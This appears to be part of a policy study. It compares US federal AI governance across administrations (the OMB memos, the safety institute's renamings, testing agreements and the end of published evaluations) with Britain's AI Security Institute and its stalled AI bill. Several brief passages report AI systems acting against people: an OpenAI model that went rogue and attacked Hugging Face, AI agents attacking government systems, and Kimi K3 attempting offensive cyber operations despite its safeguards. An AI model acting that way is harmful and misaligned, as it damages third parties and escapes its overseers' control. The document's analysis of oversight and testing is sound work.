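OMB's memoranda allow the most detailed comparison, because both administrations put their policies in the same form. M-24-10, from March 2024, and its replacement, M-25-21, set binding rules for federal agencies' use of AI, whether they build it or buy it, and cover simple statistical models as well as the latest chatbots. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) finds more continuity than change between the two. Friedler worked in Biden's White House and contributed to the first memo, so she had some reason to find that its influence had lasted. But the article quotes both versions at length, and Brookings, which compared the procurement memos as well, reached the same conclusion.

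The new memo is roughly 9,700 words long, about a third shorter than the previous one, which had 14,700. Some of the cuts may be just editing, but others clearly change the policy.

| Subject | M-24-10 (Biden, 2024) | M-25-21 (Trump, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Which uses need safeguards | Two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | One category, "high-impact", with largely the same coverage |
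| Uses presumed to need them | Includes election infrastructure, many uses in education, and copying a person's likeness without consent | Omits these three; keeps medical devices, benefits systems and police risk assessments |
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Impact assessment | Compares AI with alternative ways to do the task | Compares AI with the agency's existing processes |
| Human review and appeal | Required | Required |
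| Bias | Agencies must reduce unlawful discrimination, harmful bias and losses of equity | Agencies must look for violations of existing privacy and civil rights law |
| Telling people whom AI has affected adversely | Required for rights-impacting uses | No requirement |
| Option to refuse an AI-enabled decision | Required for rights-impacting uses, with exceptions | No requirement |
| Waivers | An agency's chief AI officer may grant them | The same, with public disclosure |
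| Systems that fall short | Stop using them, from 1 December 2024 | Stop using them, from April 2026 |

The protections lost are mostly those for individuals. If an agency stops someone's benefits because of a fraud-detection model's score, under both memos that person should be able to get a human to review the decision. But the new memo no longer requires the agency to tell them that AI was involved, so they may never learn there was a score to challenge, which makes the right to appeal harder to use.

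M-25-21 still covers discrimination that is already illegal, but the change on bias is larger than its wording suggests because Trump has also narrowed what the executive branch treats as illegal. In an April 2025 order he rejected disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be unlawful if it harms one group much more than another without good reason, even if nobody intended that. Friedler and Selbst point out that this doctrine matters more for AI than intentional discrimination does, since a model can produce unequal results without anyone meaning it to. They think the cuts on bias were deliberate, partly because the new memo never uses the words "equity" or "bias".

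The reasons for other changes are less clear. Biden's memo asked agencies that couldn't measure an AI system's benefits to show that AI suited the task better than alternatives. Trump's memo asks only for a comparison with existing processes. OMB may have wanted to make AI easier to adopt, or it may have thought that agencies needed less guidance after a year of working with the first memo.

The delayed deadline gets less attention than the wording, though it could matter as much. Agencies originally had until December 2024 to bring their systems into compliance or switch them off. The new memo gave them about another year from April 2025. Agencies reported more than 1,700 AI uses for 2024, 227 of them high-impact. For those 227, the requirement to stop using a system without safeguards was suspended for most of Trump's first year back in office.

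Brookings found that OMB kept most of the principles in its procurement memos and tightened a few. Unlike the earlier version, M-25-22 bars vendors from training commercial models on the government's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. It also urges agencies to buy American AI. The memo binds agencies but not their suppliers, so its effect depends on whether agencies write its terms into their contracts.

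### Why agencies' duties lasted and developers' duties did not

There is a strong case that policy on the government's own use of AI continued from Biden to Trump. Friedler and Selbst count five points on which both administrations agreed: identifying high-impact uses, appointing officials responsible for them, setting minimum safeguards, forbidding use without those safeguards, and publishing an inventory. Brookings went further and found federal AI policy consistent across nearly a decade, starting in Trump's first term. Trump might have been expected to cancel the memo outright, since he regarded Biden's whole approach as an obstacle.

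One reason he didn't is that the memo never depended on Biden's order alone. In December 2020 Trump signed an order, which Biden left in force, setting principles for agencies' use of AI and requiring them to list their uses. Congress passed the AI in Government Act the same month, telling OMB to write guidance for agencies. A 2022 statute repeated that instruction, required inventories of AI uses and told OMB to draw on the principles in Trump's order. OMB released its first draft for comment two days after Biden signed his order, so it must have started work earlier. After the revocation, OMB was still legally required to issue guidance.

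The reporting duty for developers also rested on a statute, but the Defense Production Act only allows a president to collect information, whereas the AI in Government Act requires OMB to produce guidance. Once Trump withdrew the instruction to collect reports, officials could legally stop asking for them.

The law still required OMB to issue guidance, but left the new government a lot of freedom over its content. Congress had required the guidance to deal with discrimination and other risks, but had not required agencies to notify people or let them refuse an AI decision. OMB dropped its own requirements to do so without a vote in Congress.

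The law doesn't explain everything that continued, either. The chief AI officers came from Biden's order and memo, not from either of the two statutes, yet Trump kept them and gave agencies without one 60 days to make an appointment. These officials are useful to a president who wants agencies to adopt AI quickly. Friedler and Selbst argue that any government this size needs a document like the memo to turn general principles into instructions that thousands of AI projects can follow. They also note that rewriting everything would have meant repeating a lot of work, and that some of the same people were involved. Michael Kratsios and Lynne Parker, who led AI policy in the White House in 2025, had both worked on it in Trump's first term, and Parker had also served under Biden. With only one handover to examine, it is hard to tell how much each of these reasons mattered.

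Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) argue instead, in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, that the institutions kept their form but changed their purpose. In their account, agencies under Biden could adopt AI once they had the right controls, while under Trump the controls are meant to support adoption without slowing it down. They compared the membership under each president of the Chief AI Officers Council, which coordinates these officials across the government. Biden's council had 17 members, from fields including policy, science, health and law. Trump's had nine, mostly from cybersecurity, data and operations, and 89 percent of them had come from government jobs, compared with 19 percent of Biden's.

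The contrast in job histories is weaker evidence than it looks. The 89 percent figure is eight of nine members, so two different appointments would change it a good deal, and the Trump council was still taking shape. The comparison also uses the jobs Biden's members held before joining the council but the current jobs of Trump's members, which could account for some of the gap. The memos are better evidence for this reading, because OMB removed the protections that individuals could invoke against an agency and kept the ones that agencies apply to themselves.

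The break was much sharper for frontier models. The revocation ended the continuing duty that Biden's order had placed on developers to disclose their training plans and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Companies' separate voluntary commitments on security testing remained, but ARI noted at the time that it was uncertain whether companies would keep honouring them. The government kept the information it had collected in the January 2024 survey, but the models described there were soon out of date. NIST's published guidance also remained available, though companies did not have to follow it.

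Friedler and Selbst, like Brookings, wrote mainly about how agencies use AI, where the safeguards protect benefit claimants, patients and job applicants. Continuity in these safeguards offers little reassurance about models that could help make a biological weapon. The Biden administration went furthest towards a permanent system in the area where the law already required one, but on frontier reporting it only got as far as proposing a rule in its final months. Trump issued the next significant order on frontier models in June 2026, and it concerned testing before release.

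## The US AI Safety Institute and its two changes of name

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI, and placed it inside NIST. According to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, the institute was created to support the duties that the order had given the department. When President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the institute lost part of its purpose but kept its budget and its agreements with companies, because its legal basis was the department's own powers.

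No statute named the institute, set its tasks or restricted the dismissal of its director. A Commerce secretary could therefore rename or redirect it without a vote in Congress, which dealt with it mainly through the annual spending bills.

### Testing by consent

The institute began with a broad mission. *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists standards for testing models, ways to evaluate and reduce risks, methods of authenticating AI-generated content, work against algorithmic discrimination, and AI techniques that protect privacy. The institute would also work with similar bodies abroad, such as Britain's. In February 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly as its first director, and in April Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety.

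Congress gave the office $10 million for fiscal 2024 and the same again in each of the next two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about half of one percent of NIST's budget, which was $1.85 billion in fiscal 2026 according to a letter from ARI and 25 other organisations asking House appropriators for more funding (2026). A small budget makes it especially hard to recruit for this kind of work. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that people who can test frontier models can easily earn more in the private sector, and that the government has to be able to recruit them for "tours of duty".

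NIST has no power to make a developer hand over a model, so the institute needed the companies' agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024. These gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on how to measure and reduce the risks (ANSI, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2024). They were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024).

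In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart jointly evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk. In November 2024 the institute also set up the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who work on AI and national security.

The new administration did not close the institute. Kelly left in February 2025, and Longterm Wiki records layoffs of 73 people at NIST that year, a figure that covers the whole agency and doesn't show how many worked on AI testing. But the institute was still signing partnerships. In February, a few weeks after Trump took office, Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, announced a joint research agreement with it.

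### The first renaming

On 3 June 2025 the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer be limited by "these standards", as quoted in Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. The institute had never been able to limit anyone, though, since its agreements were voluntary and companies could ignore NIST's guidance.

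Lutnick's plan also made the centre industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research on commercial AI, and gave it the tasks of assessing foreign models as well as American ones and representing the United States abroad against what the department called "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The last task is odd for a testing office, and it reversed part of the original mission, which had treated foreign governments mainly as partners.

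The plan also narrowed the range of harms covered. The 2023 mission had included discrimination, privacy and the authentication of AI-generated content, and as late as March 2024 Kelly had talked about watermarking, which marks AI output so that people can recognise it. None of these was among the priorities Nextgov reported for the renamed centre. The department now named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not models that evade human control, which Biden's order had treated as a serious security risk.

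People who followed the office disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School a month later, thought the new name marked a shift from a vision of AI governance centred on long-term risk reduction and public accountability to one centred on innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, instead welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement published by MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, and pointed to the centre's continued work on model evaluation and security vulnerabilities. ARI lobbies for more money for this work, so it had good reason to describe the change in terms the administration would like. Neither had much evidence in the summer of 2025, because the renamed centre had barely started.

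The centre's work over the following months supports Carson on testing. In *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published that September, NIST reported that the centre and the UK institute had looked for security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. Both companies then described improvements they had made as a result. NIST added that the centre had been helping American developers in this area "for the last year", which dates the start of the work to the Biden administration and means that the centre did much the same work with the same partners under both names.

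Carvao's reading better fits the choice of what to test. The July 2025 Action Plan called for the centre to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. The centre's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek followed on 30 September and reported "shortcomings and risks". Under Biden, the institute might well have tested DeepSeek too, but probably not for censorship or agreement with party talking points.

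For someone worried mostly about frontier models, the first renaming mattered fairly little, because the dropped subjects concern harms to individuals and other agencies deal with some of them. The lack of attention to loss of control may have mattered more. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told the House hearing that month that the incident underscored the urgency of the centre's mission. The department had not named that kind of danger as a priority a year earlier.

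### New agreements and two short directorships

The centre's access to models grew in 2026. On 5 May NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The centre had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

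Developers often gave the centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This let testers look for abilities that the safeguards could hide, since a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings. Officials from across government could take part or give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which had survived from 2024.

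NIST later took the announcement down without explaining why, CIO Dive reported. The removal did not itself cancel the agreements, and two sources told Transformer, in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, that the centre was still testing frontier models in July. But the agreements were already voluntary, and the removal left the public without the official description of them.

The centre's leadership was less stable. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director, and then replaced him within days. According to the department, it picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The Washington Post reported instead that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic,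 according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*.

The Post's account seems more likely. The government was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and the department never gave a reason beyond wanting "to move in a different direction". If so, the testing centre lost its director over a dispute about military contracts. The history that made Burns unacceptable to the White House had also given him recent experience of how a leading developer works, which the centre needed.

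The new director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned on 20 July, after about three months. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that the job was interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). But in April the department's spokesman had introduced Fall as the "next Director" and made no mention of a temporary appointment.

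Morris noted in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* that the department gave no public reason for the resignation. The department promised a permanent successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over in the meantime while keeping his main job, and was still acting director in November.

### The end of published evaluations

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, this was a pause while the government carried out an executive order on frontier models that Trump had signed a week earlier. The centre could continue testing models and sharing results inside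 the government.

The officials were worried about models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software and which the company at first offered only to a limited group of organisations. They had some reason for caution, because a detailed report on what such a model can do may help defenders, but attackers may also learn from it which model to use and for what. The new order went further than a pause, because it set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and gave that work to other agencies. Some officials thought the centre was already doing it.

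Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported the administration's security aims but asked it to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open results help outside researchers and that the DeepSeek reports had warned businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick in August. Khanna (2026) cited press reports that the White House had removed Burns and Fall, that the centre had taken down its documentation of the testing agreements, and that officials had blocked its assessment reports. He asked for the justification for each by 1 September.

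Both letters relied heavily on the value of exposing flaws in Chinese models, which may have been the argument most likely to persuade this administration. But Congress made its weakest case for reports on American models, which are the ones a developer might want to keep quiet.

The ban was not complete either. In late July, after the reported instruction, NIST published a preliminary assessment by the centre and the UK institute of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The two bodies found that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Part of Khanna's complaint was therefore the narrower one that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the Action Plan had specifically asked it to study.

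Since the centre now publishes so little, outsiders have learned about its work mostly from the companies involved. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* that, after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models in June and lifted them about two weeks later, Anthropic announced that the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The researchers may well have thought so, but readers have only the company's word for it, and a company has little reason to publish an unfavourable verdict.

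The Scale AI partnership produced its first public result in October, described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject, and Scale built and published the test. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered. The results gave the public useful information about chemical risks and came from work that had continued under all three of the office's names, but a private contractor released them.

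### The second renaming and the White House

In September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported. By the end of that month NIST's main web page on AI, which dates from 2017, was titled *Super intelligence*. By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name seems to follow from the order, and it keeps the words "standards" and "innovation" from the old name.

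A more important change was happening at the same time. On 12 October the news site The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would start answering to Kratsios and Cairncross at the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays the story and a White House official's explanation that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI. A Commerce official also told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier. If that is right, Cairncross was already helping to run the centre when he told it to stop publishing.

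The Associated Press described the arrangement in November as less formal, citing two former government officials who said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). An informal arrangement is harder for Congress to examine because there is no order or reorganisation plan for a committee to request.

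Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that White House officials could change or suppress findings to suit the AI industry, and that political considerations could affect decisions on matters as serious as bioweapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group on science and security policy, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make such policy. The office never had legal independence, since a Commerce secretary could always overrule its director. It did have NIST's reputation for neutral measurement, and it published reports that outsiders could check against other tests. Now that publication has stopped, officials could suppress a result they dislike without anyone outside the government finding out.

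Supporters of the move point to how little influence the centre had where it was. Transformer called it "sidelined" in July. The centre appears to have tested Anthropic's models days before the Commerce Department restricted them, but its results seem to have had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. No one in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it. The White House also left it off the list of agencies in its new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Supporters think an office with direct access to Kratsios and Cairncross could be heard before such decisions and could get money more easily.

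The argument about influence is plausible, and the British case gives it some support. The UK institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute still publishes findings. According to Transformer, the leading American companies credit the UK institute in their safety documents with finding vulnerabilities in their models, but credit the US centre with none. In the American case, however, White House officials had already restricted publication before the reporting line changed.

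The argument about money is weaker. Kratsios told Congress in July that the centre could use more, and Congress decides how much it gets. Obernolte thinks the centre will need close to $100 million a year, though his bill to put it into law would provide $20 million a year. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, has also backed a large increase. None of this depends on which office the centre's leaders report to, although a request from the president might help get an increase through Congress.

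### The office in 2024, 2025 and 2026

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, from June | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, by October |
| Mission | Model testing and standards, plus content authentication, discrimination and privacy | Security testing of American and foreign models, help for industry, resistance to foreign regulation | Much the same, while other agencies run a new classified process for cyber tests |
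| Staff | A small team inside NIST | NIST laid off 73 people across the agency | 20 to 30 full-time employees in June |
| Budget | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan |
| Company access | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Joint security tests with both | Also Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Publication | Joint tests of two models with the UK | An evaluation of DeepSeek's models | DeepSeek again in May, an order to stop in June, Kimi K3 in July |
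| Leadership | Elizabeth Kelly | Kelly left in February | Collin Burns for four days, Chris Fall for three months, then an acting director |

The staff figure for 2026 comes from the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026). The loan is $10 million over two years from a federal fund for modernising government technology, according to Transformer. Transformer counted the loan and put the UK institute's funding at almost six times the American centre's, while the Associated Press left it out and put the ratio at about eight to one. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

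The first renaming explains most of the change in mission, because both came from a change of government and Lutnick announced them together. It also explains some of the terms on which companies now provide their models, since NIST renegotiated the agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions. It doesn't explain the low budget, which has stayed at $10 million under both presidents. In 2026 the main proposals in Congress were to raise it.

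Company access grew after the first renaming, but it is hard to know how much the new name contributed. Developers may have been more willing to work with an office that promised to help them against foreign regulators, or they may have wanted a say in how the government tested their models after Mythos.

Neither renaming explains what happened to the leadership and the published reports. The centre went on publishing for a year under the name CAISI, and it was told to stop about four months before it became CAISSI. Burns and Fall had also left by then. By the spring of 2026, the government had changed its view of the models and was in a dispute with Anthropic. The same president was in office for the evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025 and the order to stop publishing in June 2026, and there was no election in between.

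The centre survived by the measure used in Lewis's study of agency closures, since it is still part of NIST and still testing models. That is a better outcome than his figures suggested for an office without a statute under a hostile president. But they measure only whether an agency exists, and people outside the government could learn less about the centre's findings on a new American model in November 2026 than in December 2024.

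## Changes of government in Britain, Canada and the European Union

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in the same week as the American one. Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, launched it in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where he was hosting the first international summit on AI safety. Like the American institute, it was not created by statute. It was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so a later minister could have closed it without a vote in Parliament.

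Labour took power in July 2024, after fourteen years of Conservative-led government, and kept the institute. Its manifesto had promised to go further than the Conservatives and regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, so it had little reason to close the institute. The higher risk that Lewis found for agencies under the other party therefore did not really apply.

### What the renaming of the British institute changed

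Peter Kyle, Labour's Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, set out the new remit. A criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes such as fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work more closely with defence scientists, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle promised in the release that its work "won't change".

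Ten days later Kyle told MPs that the new name reflected priorities that the staff "have always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). This was not quite right, because Labour had dropped bias as a subject. Bias was never the institute's main subject, but its founding document, from November 2023, listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the effects on society that it would evaluate, and its early findings, published in February 2024, covered bias in image generators.

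Kyle (2025) explained where that work would go in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He pointed to the department's work on AI assurance (checking that systems are trustworthy) and to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a small grant competition. The competition had opened before the institute existed, so it was not a new programme for the subject.

The press release did not list loss of human control among the institute's priorities, and the US Commerce Department also left it out when it renamed its own testing centre four months later. The British government was still concerned about it. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, given the same day as the press release, Kyle said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced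 systems would be "catastrophic". He repeated the concern in the letter and in the statement to Parliament.

The institute's later publications mostly match the promise that its work would stay the same. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, the strength of models' safeguards and early signs that models could escape control. It also reports how well chatbots persuade people about politics and how many people turn to them for emotional support, so research on society continued even though the institute no longer covered bias. In November 2026 the institute warned the prime minister in a letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*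 (2026). The prime minister then asked the institute to publish the letter. The American centre, by contrast, was under instructions to stop publishing its reviews of models.

The international group to which both institutes belong also dropped "safety" from its name. Ten members, including Japan, Canada and the EU, launched it as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election victory. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The renamed American centre could easily work under the new name, though several members kept "safety" in the names of their own institutes.

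### Money, staff and access

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has kept most of its budget, although the government planned a small cut from 2026/27. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The June 2025 Spending Review gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT's research plans allocate £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, compared with £66 million in 2025/26.

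The institute's budget is set to be cut by 9 percent from its 2025/26 level and then frozen at £60 million until 2029/30. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices, roughly a sixth less than the institute had that year. The November 2026 Budget probably changes this. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government did not say how much of this would go to the institute.

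Access to models is a bigger weakness for UK AISI than money. Companies give it their models voluntarily, and most of the important companies are American. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. In October, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks talking to the companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

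So the institute's main function depends on the goodwill of a foreign government as well as its own. A British statute could require companies to hand over models they want to sell in Britain, but no British government has passed one.

Cavanaugh and Singer also credit the institute with a constituency, an AI assurance industry of more than 12,500 people that has grown up around it. If they are right, this is the kind of policy feedback that Patashnik thinks protects a reform. But the industry already had about that many people in a government survey from November 2024, when the institute was a year old, so most of them probably owe their jobs to ordinary demand for audits and compliance advice. The institute's real supporters are a smaller group of ministers, security officials and researchers who use its results.

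### The computers that Labour cancelled

Labour did not keep every Conservative AI project. In August 2024, a month after taking office, it shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that Sunak's government had announced. These were an £800 million supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a set of shared computers for academics and small companies. Ministers said the Conservatives had promised the money without setting it aside.

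The government revived both projects within a year. In January 2025 it adopted a plan to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030, and the June Spending Review funded that expansion and a £750 million supercomputer for Edinburgh. The government presented both as part of its own AI Opportunities Action Plan.

The reversal seems to have had more to do with money than with party. The budget for the Edinburgh computer alone would have funded UK AISI for twelve years, and the Treasury was looking for large commitments that it could cancel before anyone had signed contracts. Closing the institute would have saved very little and lost Britain the influence it had gained at Bletchley. A new government that wants to cut spending has a reason to start with expensive projects that haven't been built, whoever proposed them.

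### The British AI law that never reached Parliament

Labour weakened its own promise to legislate, which is harder to attribute to a change of government. Its 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". A few weeks later, in the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). Nover, in *From Sunak to Starmer*, reported that the government had been expected to announce a bill that day but dropped it from the speech at the last minute without giving a reason.

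Officials did work on a bill. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, press reports described two main parts. The bill would make companies' existing voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body, which works at some distance from ministers. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* adds that companies would have had to provide their models to the institute for testing. The bill would therefore have ended the institute's dependence on voluntary access and given it some protection from a later minister.

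The government repeatedly delayed the bill. Computing attributes the delay in early 2025 to fear of a backlash from the new Trump administration, with which ministers wanted to align. If that is right, the change of government in Washington held up the British law. British ministers also wanted a trade deal and American investment in data centres, so they had reason to avoid a quarrel over American companies.

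By December 2025 the British government had more or less given up on an AI bill. Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) cites a Politico report that the bill was very unlikely, and adds that Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle, had all but confirmed this. Ministers intended to deal with some harms through online safety law instead. The King's Speech of May 2026 did not mention an AI bill.

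Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister on 20 July 2026 without a general election, so the same party kept the same majority and remained bound, at least in principle, by the same manifesto. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, Burnham almost immediately broke up DSIT, divided its work among other departments, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. A new AI Taskforce would report to him directly.

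UK AISI has survived the break-up of the ministry that housed it, partly because it is small and fairly self-contained. A government can move a hundred specialists to another department without much trouble. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, argues that the break-up was a mistake. She says that reorganisations take time and money and reduce productivity, and that the AI minister now has responsibilities split between two departments instead of the backing of one. Her criticism applies more to AI policy as a whole than to the institute, which now sits closer to the prime minister.

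Burnham did not revive the law. He was under considerable pressure to do so in the autumn of 2026, after reports that AI agents had attacked government systems abroad and after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI that could surpass or escape human control. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to UnHerd (2026). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. The same week, speakers at an event in Parliament asked for licences for advanced AI and a statutory basis for the institute (Figueiredo, 2026).

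Narayan answered that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there (Breese 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that this overstated English law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, but it is not forbidden to train.

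Even if Narayan were right about the law, it would not help much. Copyright protects authors, and a developer that paid for all its training data could build something very dangerous without infringing copyright. British copyright law also does little to restrict training done abroad. Getty Images, which sued the developer Stability AI in London for copying its pictures, had to drop its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

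In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, published four days after Breese's article, Narayan (2026) made a better argument for putting institutions before laws. He wrote that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but that they achieved little until the state created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors at first. He was right that a law does little without capable officials. But Parliament created the inspectors by statute and gave them the right to enter factories and enforce the rules, whereas UK AISI's scientists can test a model only if its developer lets them.

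A committee of MPs with a Labour majority made much the same point in November. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute and listed ten gaps in British law, including the government's lack of power to demand access to a model, require developers to report incidents, or stop a release. The committee wanted legislation to fill each gap, along with a general duty on developers to prevent harm.

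By the end of November 2026 the British government had still not promised a frontier AI law. Burnham told senior MPs on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, based on principles such as openness about risks and independent checks on developers. Khan (2026) complained in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that "principles are not laws".

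The nearest thing to legislation is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords that autumn and tightens security rules for essential services such as hospitals and water companies. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) raises the possibility of using the bill and the wider rules to address loss of control and get near misses reported. That could give the government some useful information, but mostly from the operators of essential services, whereas the duties in Labour's manifesto were for the companies that build the models.

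The change of prime minister therefore affected the institute's place in government and perhaps its funding. Burnham also gave Narayan a seat in the cabinet, though Khan recalls that he had needed persuading. The change made almost no difference to the law. Starmer's government had abandoned the bill before he left, and Burnham's did not bring it back.

### Canada's lapsed act

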